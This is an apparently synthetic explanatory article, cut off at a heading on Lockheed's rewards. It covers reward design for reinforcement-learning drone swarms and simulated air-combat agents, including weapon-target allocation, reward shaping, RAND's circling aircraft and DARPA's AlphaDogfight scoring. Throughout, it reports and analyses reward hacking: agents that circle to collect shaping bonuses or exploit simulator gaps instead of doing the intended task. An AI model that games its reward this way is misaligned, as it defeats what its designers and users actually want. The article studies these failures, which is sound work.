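# Reward design for drone swarms and air-combat agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how the agents exploit it

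## From written priorities to trained rewards

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that share a mission and coordinate with one another, usually with far fewer human operators than aircraft. Deciding which aircraft does which task, and in what order, is called task allocation. Engineers can automate it in two broad ways. They can use a planner that scores every candidate plan with a formula and chooses the best, or they can train a controller by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Researchers train simulated fighter aircraft by the same method.

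Both approaches need priorities, such as how much a destroyed target is worth compared with a lost drone. A planner's formula expresses this as a number that a commander can look up and change before each mission. In reinforcement learning, the number is part of a reward function used only during training, and the commander receives the resulting behaviour.

### Allocation by explicit weights

Operations researchers know the military form of task allocation as the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a version in which the planner chooses how many weapons to send at each target so as to maximise

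Σᵢ aᵢ (1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ bⱼ xᵢⱼ

In this formula, aᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type j hits it, xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons sent against it, and bⱼ is the cost of each. The product is the probability that every weapon sent against the target misses. The first sum is therefore the expected value of the targets destroyed, and the second is the total cost of the weapons.

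A single drone with two possible targets makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that target A has a value of 10, that an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.8, and that the drone has a 0.5 chance of not coming back. Target B has a value of only 4, but an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 and the chance of losing the drone is 0.1. Norkin's weapons are gone once fired, whereas this drone may survive, so its price counts only in proportion to the chance of losing it:

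score = value × chance of success − price of a drone × chance of losing it

| Price of a lost drone | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 − 3 = 5.0 | 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0 | A |
| 11 | 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 | 3.6 − 1.1 = 2.5 | tie |
| 12 | 8 − 6 = 2.0 | 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4 | B |

The planner's choice changes when the penalty for losing a drone reaches 11, because attacking A brings 4.4 more in expected target value but raises the chance of losing the drone by 0.4, and 4.4 divided by 0.4 is 11. The penalty sets how much target value the planner will give up to save one drone. A commander who is running short of drones can raise it from 6 to 12 and get a new plan at once.

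Commanders who dislike naming a price can instead use a form with two separate criteria, which Norkin also describes. The planner caps total spending on weapons and solves the problem for a range of budgets. This produces a curve showing the most damage available at each level of spending. Commanders can also demand a minimum probability of hitting a particular target, whatever the cost.

Current swarm planners often use several weights. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) describes a planner for rescue drones that combines seven objectives, including completion time, energy use and rescue delay, into one score with seven weights that sum to 1. The planner treats limits on battery charge, speed and obstacles as hard constraints, separate from the score. Seven weights are harder to reason about than one, particularly when some objectives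 are measured in seconds and others in units of energy. Still, an operator can inspect the weights, double one and see which assignments change.

Explicit weights also have weaknesses. The scores are only as good as the probabilities and values people supply, and a planner that works from a map of known threats has trouble when the threats move. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, give this as a reason for using reinforcement learning. In their simulation, one drone has to reach a target zone in a 10-kilometre square patrolled by five hostile drones. A conventional optimiser succeeded in 69% of test runs, a game-theoretic planner in 77%, and plain reinforcement learning in only 64%. Reinforcement learning reached 88% only after Fu and Yang added a module that predicts enemy movements and split the task among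 specialised agents. With 50 runs per method the gaps are rough, but they help explain why researchers accept the loss of a readable formula.

### How an agent learns from a reward

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft, and takes an action, such as a turn or a missile launch. The function that turns observations into actions is the policy, and in current work it is usually a neural network. After each action the simulation issues a number, the reward. Training adjusts the network's parameters so as to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run of the simulated mission):

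G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

To give an agent the planner's priorities in the two-target example, a designer sets rewards of +10 for destroying A, +4 for destroying B and −6 for losing the drone. The expected return is then 5.0 for attacking A and 3.0 for attacking B, the same as the planner's scores, and successful training produces a policy that attacks A. If the reward for losing the drone is −12 instead, training produces a policy that attacks B. Neither trained network has an entry for the loss penalty, because the reward function is used only during training. The penalty also can't be determined from the choice of target alone, since every penalty below 11 leads to an attack on A.

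The discount factor also affects priorities, although designers usually set it to keep training stable. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its nominal value. If a drone destroys a target now and is destroyed 100 steps later as a result, the kill earns the full 10 points, but the 6-point penalty for losing the drone counts as 2.2.

Fu and Yang give both a cost function and the reward that replaces it in training, which makes the translation unusually easy to follow. The cost function has one weight on path length and another on exposure to threats. The training reward instead favours progress towards the target and adds a large bonus on arrival. It subtracts a fixed amount whenever the drone is inside an enemy's detection range, and it also penalises leaving the airspace and staying under attack too long. The ratio of the progress reward to the detection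 penalty then determines how long a detour the drone will fly to stay out of sight. Fu and Yang also train three policies on different mixtures of these terms (the one for safe cruising ignores threats altogether). A switching rule gives control to the policy whose preferred action has the highest estimated value relative to that policy's own average, so the trade-off between speed and safety can change during a flight.

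Agents train in simulators because they need far too many attempts to learn on real aircraft. Fu and Yang trained theirs for 40,000 episodes. Even simulated training can be slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) cites one close-range combat study that needed 18 to 21 days for each type of agent. A commander who wants to change the penalty for losing an aircraft may therefore have to wait weeks for a new policy, whereas a planner would need only the new number.

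The agent also needs an opponent. Researchers can script opponents by hand or use self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself, so the opponents improve as the agent does. Self-play saves researchers the work of designing good opponents, but the agent meets only tactics that its own training has produced.

Pierron and Lahire list three further difficulties that arise when several agents learn at once. First, each agent's environment keeps changing because its teammates and opponents are changing their policies too, so an action that worked earlier in training may later fail in a situation that looks the same. Second, each agent observes only part of the scene. Third, when a team shares a result, it is hard to work out how much each member contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. A common remedy for the first two is to give the training algorithm information about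 the whole simulated battle while each policy acts only on what its own aircraft can observe. For credit assignment, designers choose between a team reward, which all agents share, and individual rewards for what each agent did, or they use compromises such as difference rewards, which compare the team's result with and without one agent's contribution. Many air-combat systems also arrange their policies in a hierarchy, where a high-level policy chooses among orders such as "attack" or "defend" and lower-level policies fly the aircraft accordingly.

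### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and the circling drone

The simplest reward is sparse, meaning that it scores only final outcomes, such as adding points for a destroyed target and deducting them for a lost aircraft. It states the designer's priorities directly, but agents learn from it slowly because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. If a hit requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four possible actions, random play will achieve one about once in a million attempts. Until then, the training algorithm has no successes to learn from. If losses are penalized, the agent receives that penalty long before it scores its first hit, so it is likely to learn to stay away from the enemy.

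Designers therefore shape the reward by adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as closing on a target or getting behind an opponent. Shaping often speeds up learning a great deal, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and at first did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward when heading towards the goal and lost none when heading away.

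*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 points for each move in the right direction gives a forward step a net reward of +2, while a backward step still loses 1 point. One step forward and one step back therefore add 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

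The same thing can happen to the drone. Suppose the designer wants to encourage attacks on A and adds a flat 0.1 points for every step spent within two kilometres of it. Losing the drone still subtracts 6 points, and γ is 0.99. An immediate attack has an expected return of 5.0. If the drone can circle safely within that distance, its return is 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 and so on, which adds up to 10, so the best policy under this reward is to circle the target and never attack it.

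Researchers outside military work use shaping heavily and often without much analysis. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents and found shaping in 13 of them, including rewards for staying near the middle of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. They studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight explained which parts of the reward measured success and which were only hints. Eight research groups also told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms and weights by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. This tends to remove glaring faults such as circling, but the final weights reflect what made one algorithm train well rather than anyone's considered view of how heavily a collision should count.

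### What potential-based shaping guarantees

There is a way to give hints without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a score Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the simulation. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that, for an agent learning alone, adding this term does not change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any shaping term without this form will, in some task, make the original best policy suboptimal.

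The proof of the main result comes down to a cancellation. Over an episode the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, the negative of the starting state's potential, which the agent's actions cannot affect. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

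For the circling drone, let Φ be 10 inside the ring around target A, and 0 outside it and after the episode ends. Flying into the ring adds 9.9 to the reward, which is the hint the designer wanted to give. Each further step inside the ring adds 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. Starting from inside the ring, circling forever now returns −10. Attacking immediately returns −5, which is the expected 5 from the attack minus 10 because Φ drops to 0. Without shaping, circling would return 0 and attacking 5, so attacking is better by 5 points in both cases.

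A good potential estimates the return the agent can still expect from each state. Klassen gives the example of a grid world in which a move succeeds 80% of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 approximates the number of steps left, and the negative of that number serves as the potential. The theorem also holds for poor estimates, but they slow learning.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the shaping rewards do not fully cancel if an episode ends in a state whose potential is not zero, because nothing offsets the last term. In its example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 or one with no reward. If the designer gives the zero-reward state a potential of 1,000 and the other a potential of 10, the shaped reward favors the zero-reward state for any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever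 an episode ends fixes the problem. This matters for air combat, where episodes typically end with a kill or when time runs out. A potential that scores good firing positions and does not drop to zero at the end rewards the agent for holding a good position when time runs out, whether or not it ever fires.

The other detail is the discount factor γ in F. Fu and Yang describe their progress reward as potential-based, but their printed formula rewards the plain change in distance and omits γ, while their training uses γ = 0.99. Compared with a true potential-based term, this adds a penalty at every step equal to 1% of the progress weight times the remaining distance. The agent therefore loses slightly more reward for detours far from the target than the rest of the reward implies. The effect may be minor beside the detection penalty, but it shifts the agent's priorities in a way the design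 does not show.

Potential-based shaping also does not correct errors in the underlying reward. If the designer set the penalty for losing a drone at 6 and the commander would have set it at 12, the penalty is still 6 after shaping.

The guarantee is weaker with several learning agents. Each agent's best choice may depend on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy. Theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A task can have several equilibria, some much better for the team than others. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. It does change how the agents explore, and this can determine which equilibrium they reach.

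They demonstrated this with a game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe outcome worth 9 or to a state where both agents must choose the same action. A match earns 10 and a mismatch costs 10. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times:

| Extra reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| None | On the best outcome (10) in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | On the best outcome in 100% of cases |
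| Potential that favours mismatching | On the safe outcome (9), never on the best |
| Flat bonuses, with the largest for a mismatch | On the mismatch (−10) |

The bad potential could not make the agents settle on a mismatch, since a mismatch is not an equilibrium, but it did steer them away from the best outcome. They also settled sooner, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 without shaping, so fast and stable learning is not evidence that a swarm has learned the right thing. The flat bonuses, which are not potential-based, changed the equilibria themselves.

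This is a toy problem with six states, so the percentages are little guide to how a swarm of neural networks would behave, but the proof is general. Devlin (2013) concludes in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the single-agent guarantee does not carry over to groups. Shaping may lead a group to a different behaviour, though always one that it could have learned without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to potentials that change during training in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. A sound shaping term therefore cannot make circling profitable, but it can shift a swarm from a bold coordinated attack to a cautious one, or the reverse.

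### Four kinds of unwanted behaviour

Reports of trained agents behaving strangely often conflate several failures that have different causes and remedies. The two-target drone can exhibit all of them.

| Kind | What the drone does | Return in training | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation | Circles A to collect the flat bonus and never attacks | High | The reward's terms |
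| Simulator exploitation | Attacks A through a gap in radar cover that exists only in the simulation | High | The simulator |
| Learning collapse | Turns left at every step, whatever it observes | Low | The training algorithm |
| Unintended trade-off | Attacks A and dies half the time, because the designer entered 6 and the commander would have said 12 | High | The reward's prices |

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high return without achieving what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues object that the latter two names blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The bicycle is one example, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, cite another, a boat-racing agent that circled a small area collecting the same bonus items and never finished the race. They argue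 that every shaping term gives a policy one more thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they have fewer parts.

Simulator exploitation is behaviour that succeeds only because the simulation leaves out or misrepresents something real. Changing the rewards will not reliably fix it, since the agent may already be pursuing the right goal in an inaccurate simulation. According to Pierron and Lahire, many air-combat studies give the agent full knowledge of the opponent's position, simplify radar and missile lock-on, or assume that teammates communicate perfectly. An agent trained under those conditions can come to depend on information that no real sensor would supply.

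Learning collapse is a failure of the training algorithm that leaves the policy repeating a useless action regardless of the reward. It can happen when a policy settles on one action too early and stops trying alternatives. A standard precaution is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours varied actions. Yang and colleagues describe it as the main protection against this kind of collapse in language models, and Pierron and Lahire describe a similar term in soft actor-critic, an algorithm widely used in air-combat research.

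An unintended trade-off is harder to notice, because the agent still destroys targets and comes home some of the time. The numbers in the reward determine how it trades its own survival against destroying targets, and nobody chose that balance on purpose. Knox and colleagues looked for such trade-offs in published driving rewards. For nine of the papers, they could compare the return of a car that crashes halfway through its trip with that of a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash scored higher. They then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked, which is the same kind of calculation as finding the value of 11 at which the drone changes targets. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say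 it should not be judged by road standards.

There is a serious argument for those low penalties. If the penalty for a crash is too high, an agent that still drives badly scores best by staying parked, so it stops learning. Designers of air-combat agents face the same problem when they set the penalty for losing an aircraft. Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but think a low penalty should be temporary. They suggest raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that is already competent.

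Behaviour alone often does not show which failure has occurred. A drone that hangs back from the fight may be responding sensibly to a heavy loss penalty, or its training may have collapsed. To distinguish the two, Knox and colleagues propose editing a recorded episode as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour; if it scores lower, the agent has failed to learn the better-rewarded alternative. The test requires access to the reward function, and published work often omits even the returns. Of the eight shaped-reward driving papers they examined closely, only three reported return. In the other five, a reader cannot easily tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalised collisions too lightly.

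## RAND's drones against air defences: circling aircraft and no setting for risk

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation in the United States, saw simulated aircraft behave much like the hypothetical drone that circles target A. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the aircraft to attack missile sites, but many of them flew in circles instead. The study was an early proof of concept, and researchers have since learned a good deal about why such training fails. It is still worth examining because Zhang and colleagues reported failures as well as successes and offered two different explanations for the circling.

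### The mission and the simulator

In suppression of enemy air defences, aircraft try to destroy or disable the surface-to-air missile sites that protect an area, so that other aircraft can fly there. Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of aircraft. Strike aircraft carry the weapons. Jammers interfere with a site's ability to detect and track aircraft by radar. Decoys draw the site's attention and missiles. A strike aircraft that arrives just after a decoy has a much better chance than one that arrives alone, so a good plan depends on where each aircraft flies and the order in which they arrive.

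RAND wanted to help planners invent and test new ways of fighting by letting a program play through a mission far more often than people could. A human planner could therefore look at the routes before anyone flew them, but could not see the priorities behind them.

The prototype connected open-source machine-learning software to AFSIM (the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling), a combat simulator standard in the US Department of Defense. Because training in a detailed simulator is slow, Zhang and colleagues also used AFGYM, a faster but less detailed simulator, and kept the missions highly simplified. They did not establish how much computing time it would take to train dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

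Records of real missions could not replace simulation, because very few exist and the attackers succeeded in virtually all of them. A program trained on those records would have almost no examples of what gets an aircraft destroyed, so the policies learned about danger only from the simulator's rules. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Maneuvering and Firing Decisions in SEAD Operations* (Garcia, 2025) later used the more detailed setting, AFSIM itself, to train agents for three missions against air defences. Its simulated aircraft move and rotate in all three dimensions.

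Zhang and colleagues tried two training algorithms, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). Both train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return the policy can expect from each state. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the critic estimated. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A3C runs many copies of the simulation in parallel, and each copy sends its updates to a shared network as soon as they are ready. A batch of unlucky missions can change the policy a lot.

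PPO restrains this. For each action in a batch of recorded missions, it maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that the old policy chose a successful turn 10% of the time. Raising that probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so this action gives the algorithm no reason to go beyond 12% until it has collected new missions.

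### How the aircraft came to circle

The RAND study's first explanation for the circling is the reward. Early in training, the aircraft flew more or less at random. The missile site shot down those that came near it, which brought a penalty, while those that wandered off survived, so the policy learned to fly away. The researchers then added a penalty for flying away. Approaching the site and leaving it now both led to penalties, and the aircraft learned to avoid both by flying in circles.

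To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that destroying the site earns 10 points, losing the aircraft subtracts 10, and every attack ends in one or the other. The second version of the reward also subtracts a total of 5 points from an aircraft that flies away.

| Behaviour | Return under the first reward | Return with a penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a beginner (5% success) | −9 | −9 |
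| Fly away | 0 | −5 |
| Circle outside missile range | 0 | 0 |
| Attack by a skilled policy (96% success) | +9.2 | +9.2 |

The new penalty makes it a bad choice to leave, but a beginner's attack still returns −9, so circling is the beginner's best option. A skilled attack earns 9.2, far more than circling. If p is the chance of success, attacking returns 20p − 10, so it beats circling only when the aircraft succeeds more than half the time. If a policy starts to attack more often before it is that skilled, its return falls and training pushes it back to circling. Circling is therefore a local optimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse although a large change would improve it.

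That is a milder fault than the one in the earlier example of the drone with a flat bonus, where circling was the best policy under the reward. Which of the two faults RAND's reward had depends on the size of its terms. If the penalty for losing an aircraft were large enough, even a skilled policy would do better to circle.

*Keeping Your Distance* (2019) describes a similar trap in a toy navigation task, where a reward for getting closer to the goal created a spot where the policy got stuck. When the researchers added a bonus for keeping away from that spot, which they could see because the task was so small, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. In general, a fixed correction may create a new local optimum elsewhere, much as the penalty for flying away did. The paper's method estimates where the trap is from the places where the agent's attempts end, so the correction can move as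 the policy changes.

Potential-based shaping would probably not have been enough either, because it leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. An immediate reward for each step towards the site might have helped the aircraft discover a successful attack, but a clumsy attack would still have scored lower than not attacking.

### A bad reward or a failure to learn

The second explanation in the RAND study is learning collapse. The main evidence for it is that every run with the A3C algorithm had ended in circling by 3,000 training iterations, whereas only 5 to 10% of runs with PPO collapsed.

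PPO ended up circling much less often than A3C, which suggests that better behaviour was available and that A3C failed to learn it. If the reward had made circling the best behaviour, a better algorithm should have circled more reliably. This inference assumes that both algorithms had the same reward and starting positions; otherwise, part of the gap could come from the set-up.

The circular flight path also fits a collapse, because a collapsed policy that keeps issuing the same turn would fly the aircraft in a circle even with no penalty for leaving. But collapse does not explain why the aircraft first learned to fly away and began to circle after the researchers had penalised flying away. That order is what one would expect if the policy was responding to the reward.

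Later research complicates the explanation for the collapse. Zhang and colleagues described PPO as a step in the right direction because its built-in constraints stop the network's parameters from changing too much at each iteration. Strictly, PPO's clipping acts on the probabilities of actions rather than on the parameters, and it removes the incentive to push those probabilities further. Corrections made for one situation can still shift what the network does in another. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari video games and on simulated walking and running robots, and saw performance collapse in three of the six games and three of four robot tasks. They traced the collapse to a loss of variety in the activity of the policy network's last hidden layer, which made the network treat different situations as alike. As this got worse,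 clipping stopped restraining the updates, and the agents could not recover.

Moalla and colleagues also varied how many times PPO reused each batch of experience. More reuse brought the collapse on sooner, but less reuse only delayed it. The 5 to 10% in the RAND study is therefore best read as a rate for that study's run length and settings, since a run that looked healthy might have collapsed if training had continued.

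Their collapsed agents do not obviously match RAND's circling aircraft, though, because those agents chose almost at random among the available actions, with the same odds in every situation. An aircraft that turns left or right at random wanders. A steady circle looks more like the result of a policy settling on an action too early, which an entropy bonus is meant to prevent.

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analyse why that sort of early certainty is hard to undo. They study PPO policies that choose continuous actions, such as a rate of turn, by drawing from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the policy does nearly the same thing each time. They prove, under fairly mild conditions, that as σ shrinks, the average size of the training corrections grows at least in proportion to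 1/σ, and the sharpest curvature of the training objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ roughly doubles the corrections and quadruples the curvature, which cuts the largest learning step that keeps training stable to about a quarter. Further training is therefore likely to destabilise a policy that has narrowed onto one turn, even when it needs only a gentle correction. They add that the field has no consensus on why networks lose the ability to learn, and that many of the proposed causes have counter-examples.

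The most plausible explanation of the RAND result is that the penalties made circling tolerable and that A3C was bad at getting out of it. Knox and colleagues' editing test would help to separate these two causes. If destroying a target earned any sizeable reward, a recording edited to replace the circling with a successful attack would probably score higher than the original, which would point to a failure of learning.

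### Starting close to the target

Zhang and colleagues report that they remedied this by starting the aircraft close to their targets, which makes an untrained policy more likely to succeed by luck. In the earlier example, random play made ten correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts. An attack from nearby that needs only three such choices succeeds once in 64. The algorithm then has some successes to learn from, and the policy can become skilled enough for attacking to be worthwhile before it learns to stay away.

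The remedy also removes part of the problem the planner is supposed to solve. Much of the difficulty in attacking a missile site lies in the approach, including choosing a route and timing the jammer or decoy. A policy that always starts near its target gets little practice at this. Designers can move the starting points outward as the policy improves, but they then have to find the right pace by trial and error.

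Zhang and colleagues remarked that their shaped reward was approaching a rule-based system. Each correction added a piece of tactical advice to the training, telling the agents not to get shot down, not to leave, or where to begin. With enough corrections, the designers have more or less written the tactics themselves, and it becomes unclear what the learning is for. RAND researchers returned to that question four years later. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) found that learned mission planners typically perform worse than conventional optimisation, though they can respond better to a changing environment.

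Shaping has a reasonable defence here, since human pilots also learn from instructors' advice, and a policy that begins with hints may go on to find combinations that nobody wrote down. Zhang and colleagues did see cooperation of this kind, with strike aircraft exploiting the effect of a jammer or decoy on the missile site. But a penalty in a reward function is less dependable than an explicit rule. An officer can read the rule "never leave the area" and rely on the program to follow it. If the reward function only penalises leaving, the trained policy will leave whenever other terms outweigh the penalty, and the officer can see neither the penalty nor the point at which this happens.

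### What the PPO policies achieved

On the simplest mission, with a single strike aircraft, PPO succeeded in 96% of 10,000 simulated runs. With that many runs, the statistical margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points. The main uncertainty is whether the simplified missile site behaves like a real one, and more runs in the same simulator cannot reduce it.

Adding a decoy made the task much harder. The success rate was 80% when the aircraft started from fixed positions and 18% when the starting positions varied. From a fixed start, the policy can succeed with something close to a memorised sequence of turns, but when the positions vary it must use its observations to decide where to send the decoy and how long the strike aircraft should wait. The study concludes that trained algorithms should cope fairly easily with changes in the number and location of aircraft and missile sites.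 The decoy results give little support for this conclusion, though it may hold for policies with more training.

Success rates are also a poor measure of risk. If the strike aircraft were lost in every failed mission and survived every successful one, a 96% success rate would mean 24 targets destroyed for each aircraft lost. At 80% the ratio would be 4 to 1, and at 18% the planner would lose between four and five aircraft for each target destroyed. But a mission can also fail because the aircraft circles until time runs out, in which case the aircraft survives. Two policies with the same success rate can therefore lose quite different numbers of aircraft per target, so a commander would need to see losses separately from failures.

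The decoys show how hard it is to infer a planner's priorities from behaviour. Losing a decoy did not count as mission failure, so the obvious plan was to send it straight at the missile site to draw its missiles, yet some decoys stayed away. Someone who saw only the flight paths might conclude that the planner valued decoys highly, although the definition of success gave them no value.

Several things could produce this behaviour. The training reward is separate from the mission score, so a shaping term can penalise a decoy's destruction even when the mission score ignores it. An aircraft that is shot down early also collects no further rewards. Credit assignment could also be the problem, because a decoy's sacrifice helps only if the strike aircraft then uses the opening, which it usually fails to do early in training. The decoy's approach therefore brings no reward at first, and the policy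 may drop it before the strike aircraft learns to use the opening. Training may also have partly collapsed, as it did in some of the other PPO runs. These causes need different fixes, but a recording of the flight looks much the same in each case.

### A planner with no knob for risk

Zhang and colleagues warned that a planner of this kind might sacrifice a few aircraft to save more. They also noted that their framework had no "knob" for risk, so a commander could not ask for a more cautious or more aggressive plan. In their recommendations, they wrote that small changes in a reward function can alter behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and that designers must take care to capture risk and intent in it.

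An obvious first step is to penalise every loss during training, which would correct an omission in the case of decoys. If destroying a target earns 10 points and losing a decoy carries no penalty, it is worth sacrificing a decoy to raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%. With a 1-point penalty, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. Other researchers have made survival part of the objective. *Development of UCAV fleet autonomy by reinforcement learning* describes a fleet of uncrewed combat aircraft trained with PPO on several measures of mission success at once, including the fleet's probability of survival.

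A larger penalty for losing an aircraft also makes the circling problem worse. With a reward of 10 points for the target and a penalty of 10 for losing the aircraft, attacking beats circling once it succeeds more than 50% of the time. Raising the penalty to 40 moves that threshold to 80%, which is harder for an agent to reach early in training. Knox and colleagues' suggestion of raising the penalty as the agent improves would apply here too.

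Penalising the loss of aircraft does not address the warning about sacrifice, and a setting for risk would have to do more than change the size of the penalty. Suppose twelve aircraft have to get past a missile site, and two plans are equally likely to succeed. In the first, two aircraft go ahead and are certain to be lost, and the other ten pass safely. In the second, all twelve go together, with an 80% chance that none is lost and a 20% chance that all are. The first plan loses 2 aircraft on average and the second loses 2.4.

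| Rule for losses | Two aircraft go ahead | All twelve go together | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points per aircraft | 12 points lost | 14.4 points lost on average | Two go ahead |
| 12 points per aircraft | 24 points lost | 28.8 points lost on average | Two go ahead |
| No aircraft may face more than a 50% chance of loss | Not allowed | Allowed | All go together |

Doubling the penalty for each lost aircraft changes nothing, because training with any fixed penalty per aircraft minimises the average number of losses, and sacrificing two aircraft does that. Many commanders would agree with this choice for cheap uncrewed drones, but many would refuse to send two crews to certain death. A commander who objects needs a different rule, such as the limit in the last row, and the designers have to build it into the training.

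Even a well-chosen penalty or limit stays fixed once training ends. A commander using RAND's planner could still change the mission, for example by holding the decoys back or moving the starting positions, and could reject a route that looked too dangerous. But to plan with a higher penalty for losing an aircraft, the staff would have to train a new policy or have several ready that were trained with different penalties. Some newer policies take the penalty as an input, so the user can adjust it within the range covered in training.

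The simulator's estimate of the danger is fixed in the same way. Suppose the designers set the penalty for losing an aircraft at 40 points, and the simulated missile site shoots down one attacker in ten. The policy will attack, because the expected gain is 9 points and the expected loss is 4. If the real site shoots down three in ten, the expected gain falls to 7 and the expected loss rises to 12, so by the designers' own penalty the aircraft should stay away. A planner with an explicit formula would change its answer as soon as an analyst entered the new probability. The trained policy would keep attacking unless its observations indicated the greater danger and it had learned in training to respond to that information.

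## The AlphaDogfight Trials: head-on gun attacks and what the simulation left out

The winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials learned to fly straight at the enemy, whereas RAND's simulated aircraft often learned to stay away. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, ran the contest in 2019 and 2020 as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme meant to build pilots' trust in automated air combat.

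### The contest and its scoring

Eight teams spent less than a year training agents for one-against-one dogfights between simulated fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of its organiser, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents, from a "zombie" that flew straight and level to an agent trained by self-play. The teams' agents fought these opponents in November 2019 and January 2020. The final, in August 2020, added a round-robin among the teams and a knockout for the best four.

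Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the scoring rule. The simulated gun fires no bullets. An aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extends from the attacker's nose. If d is the distance in feet, then

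damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The gun's damage rate was 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1.0 at 500 feet, and the gun did no damage inside 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it descended below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw. Each agent received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor error.

This score is sparse, since an untrained agent almost never holds its nose within one degree of a moving target. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping based on expert knowledge often encourages unintended behaviour, and that it narrows the range of tactics an agent can find. They relied on self-play and gradually harder tasks to train their own agents. Lockheed's team shaped its rewards heavily and published the formulas.

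### Lockheed's four rewards

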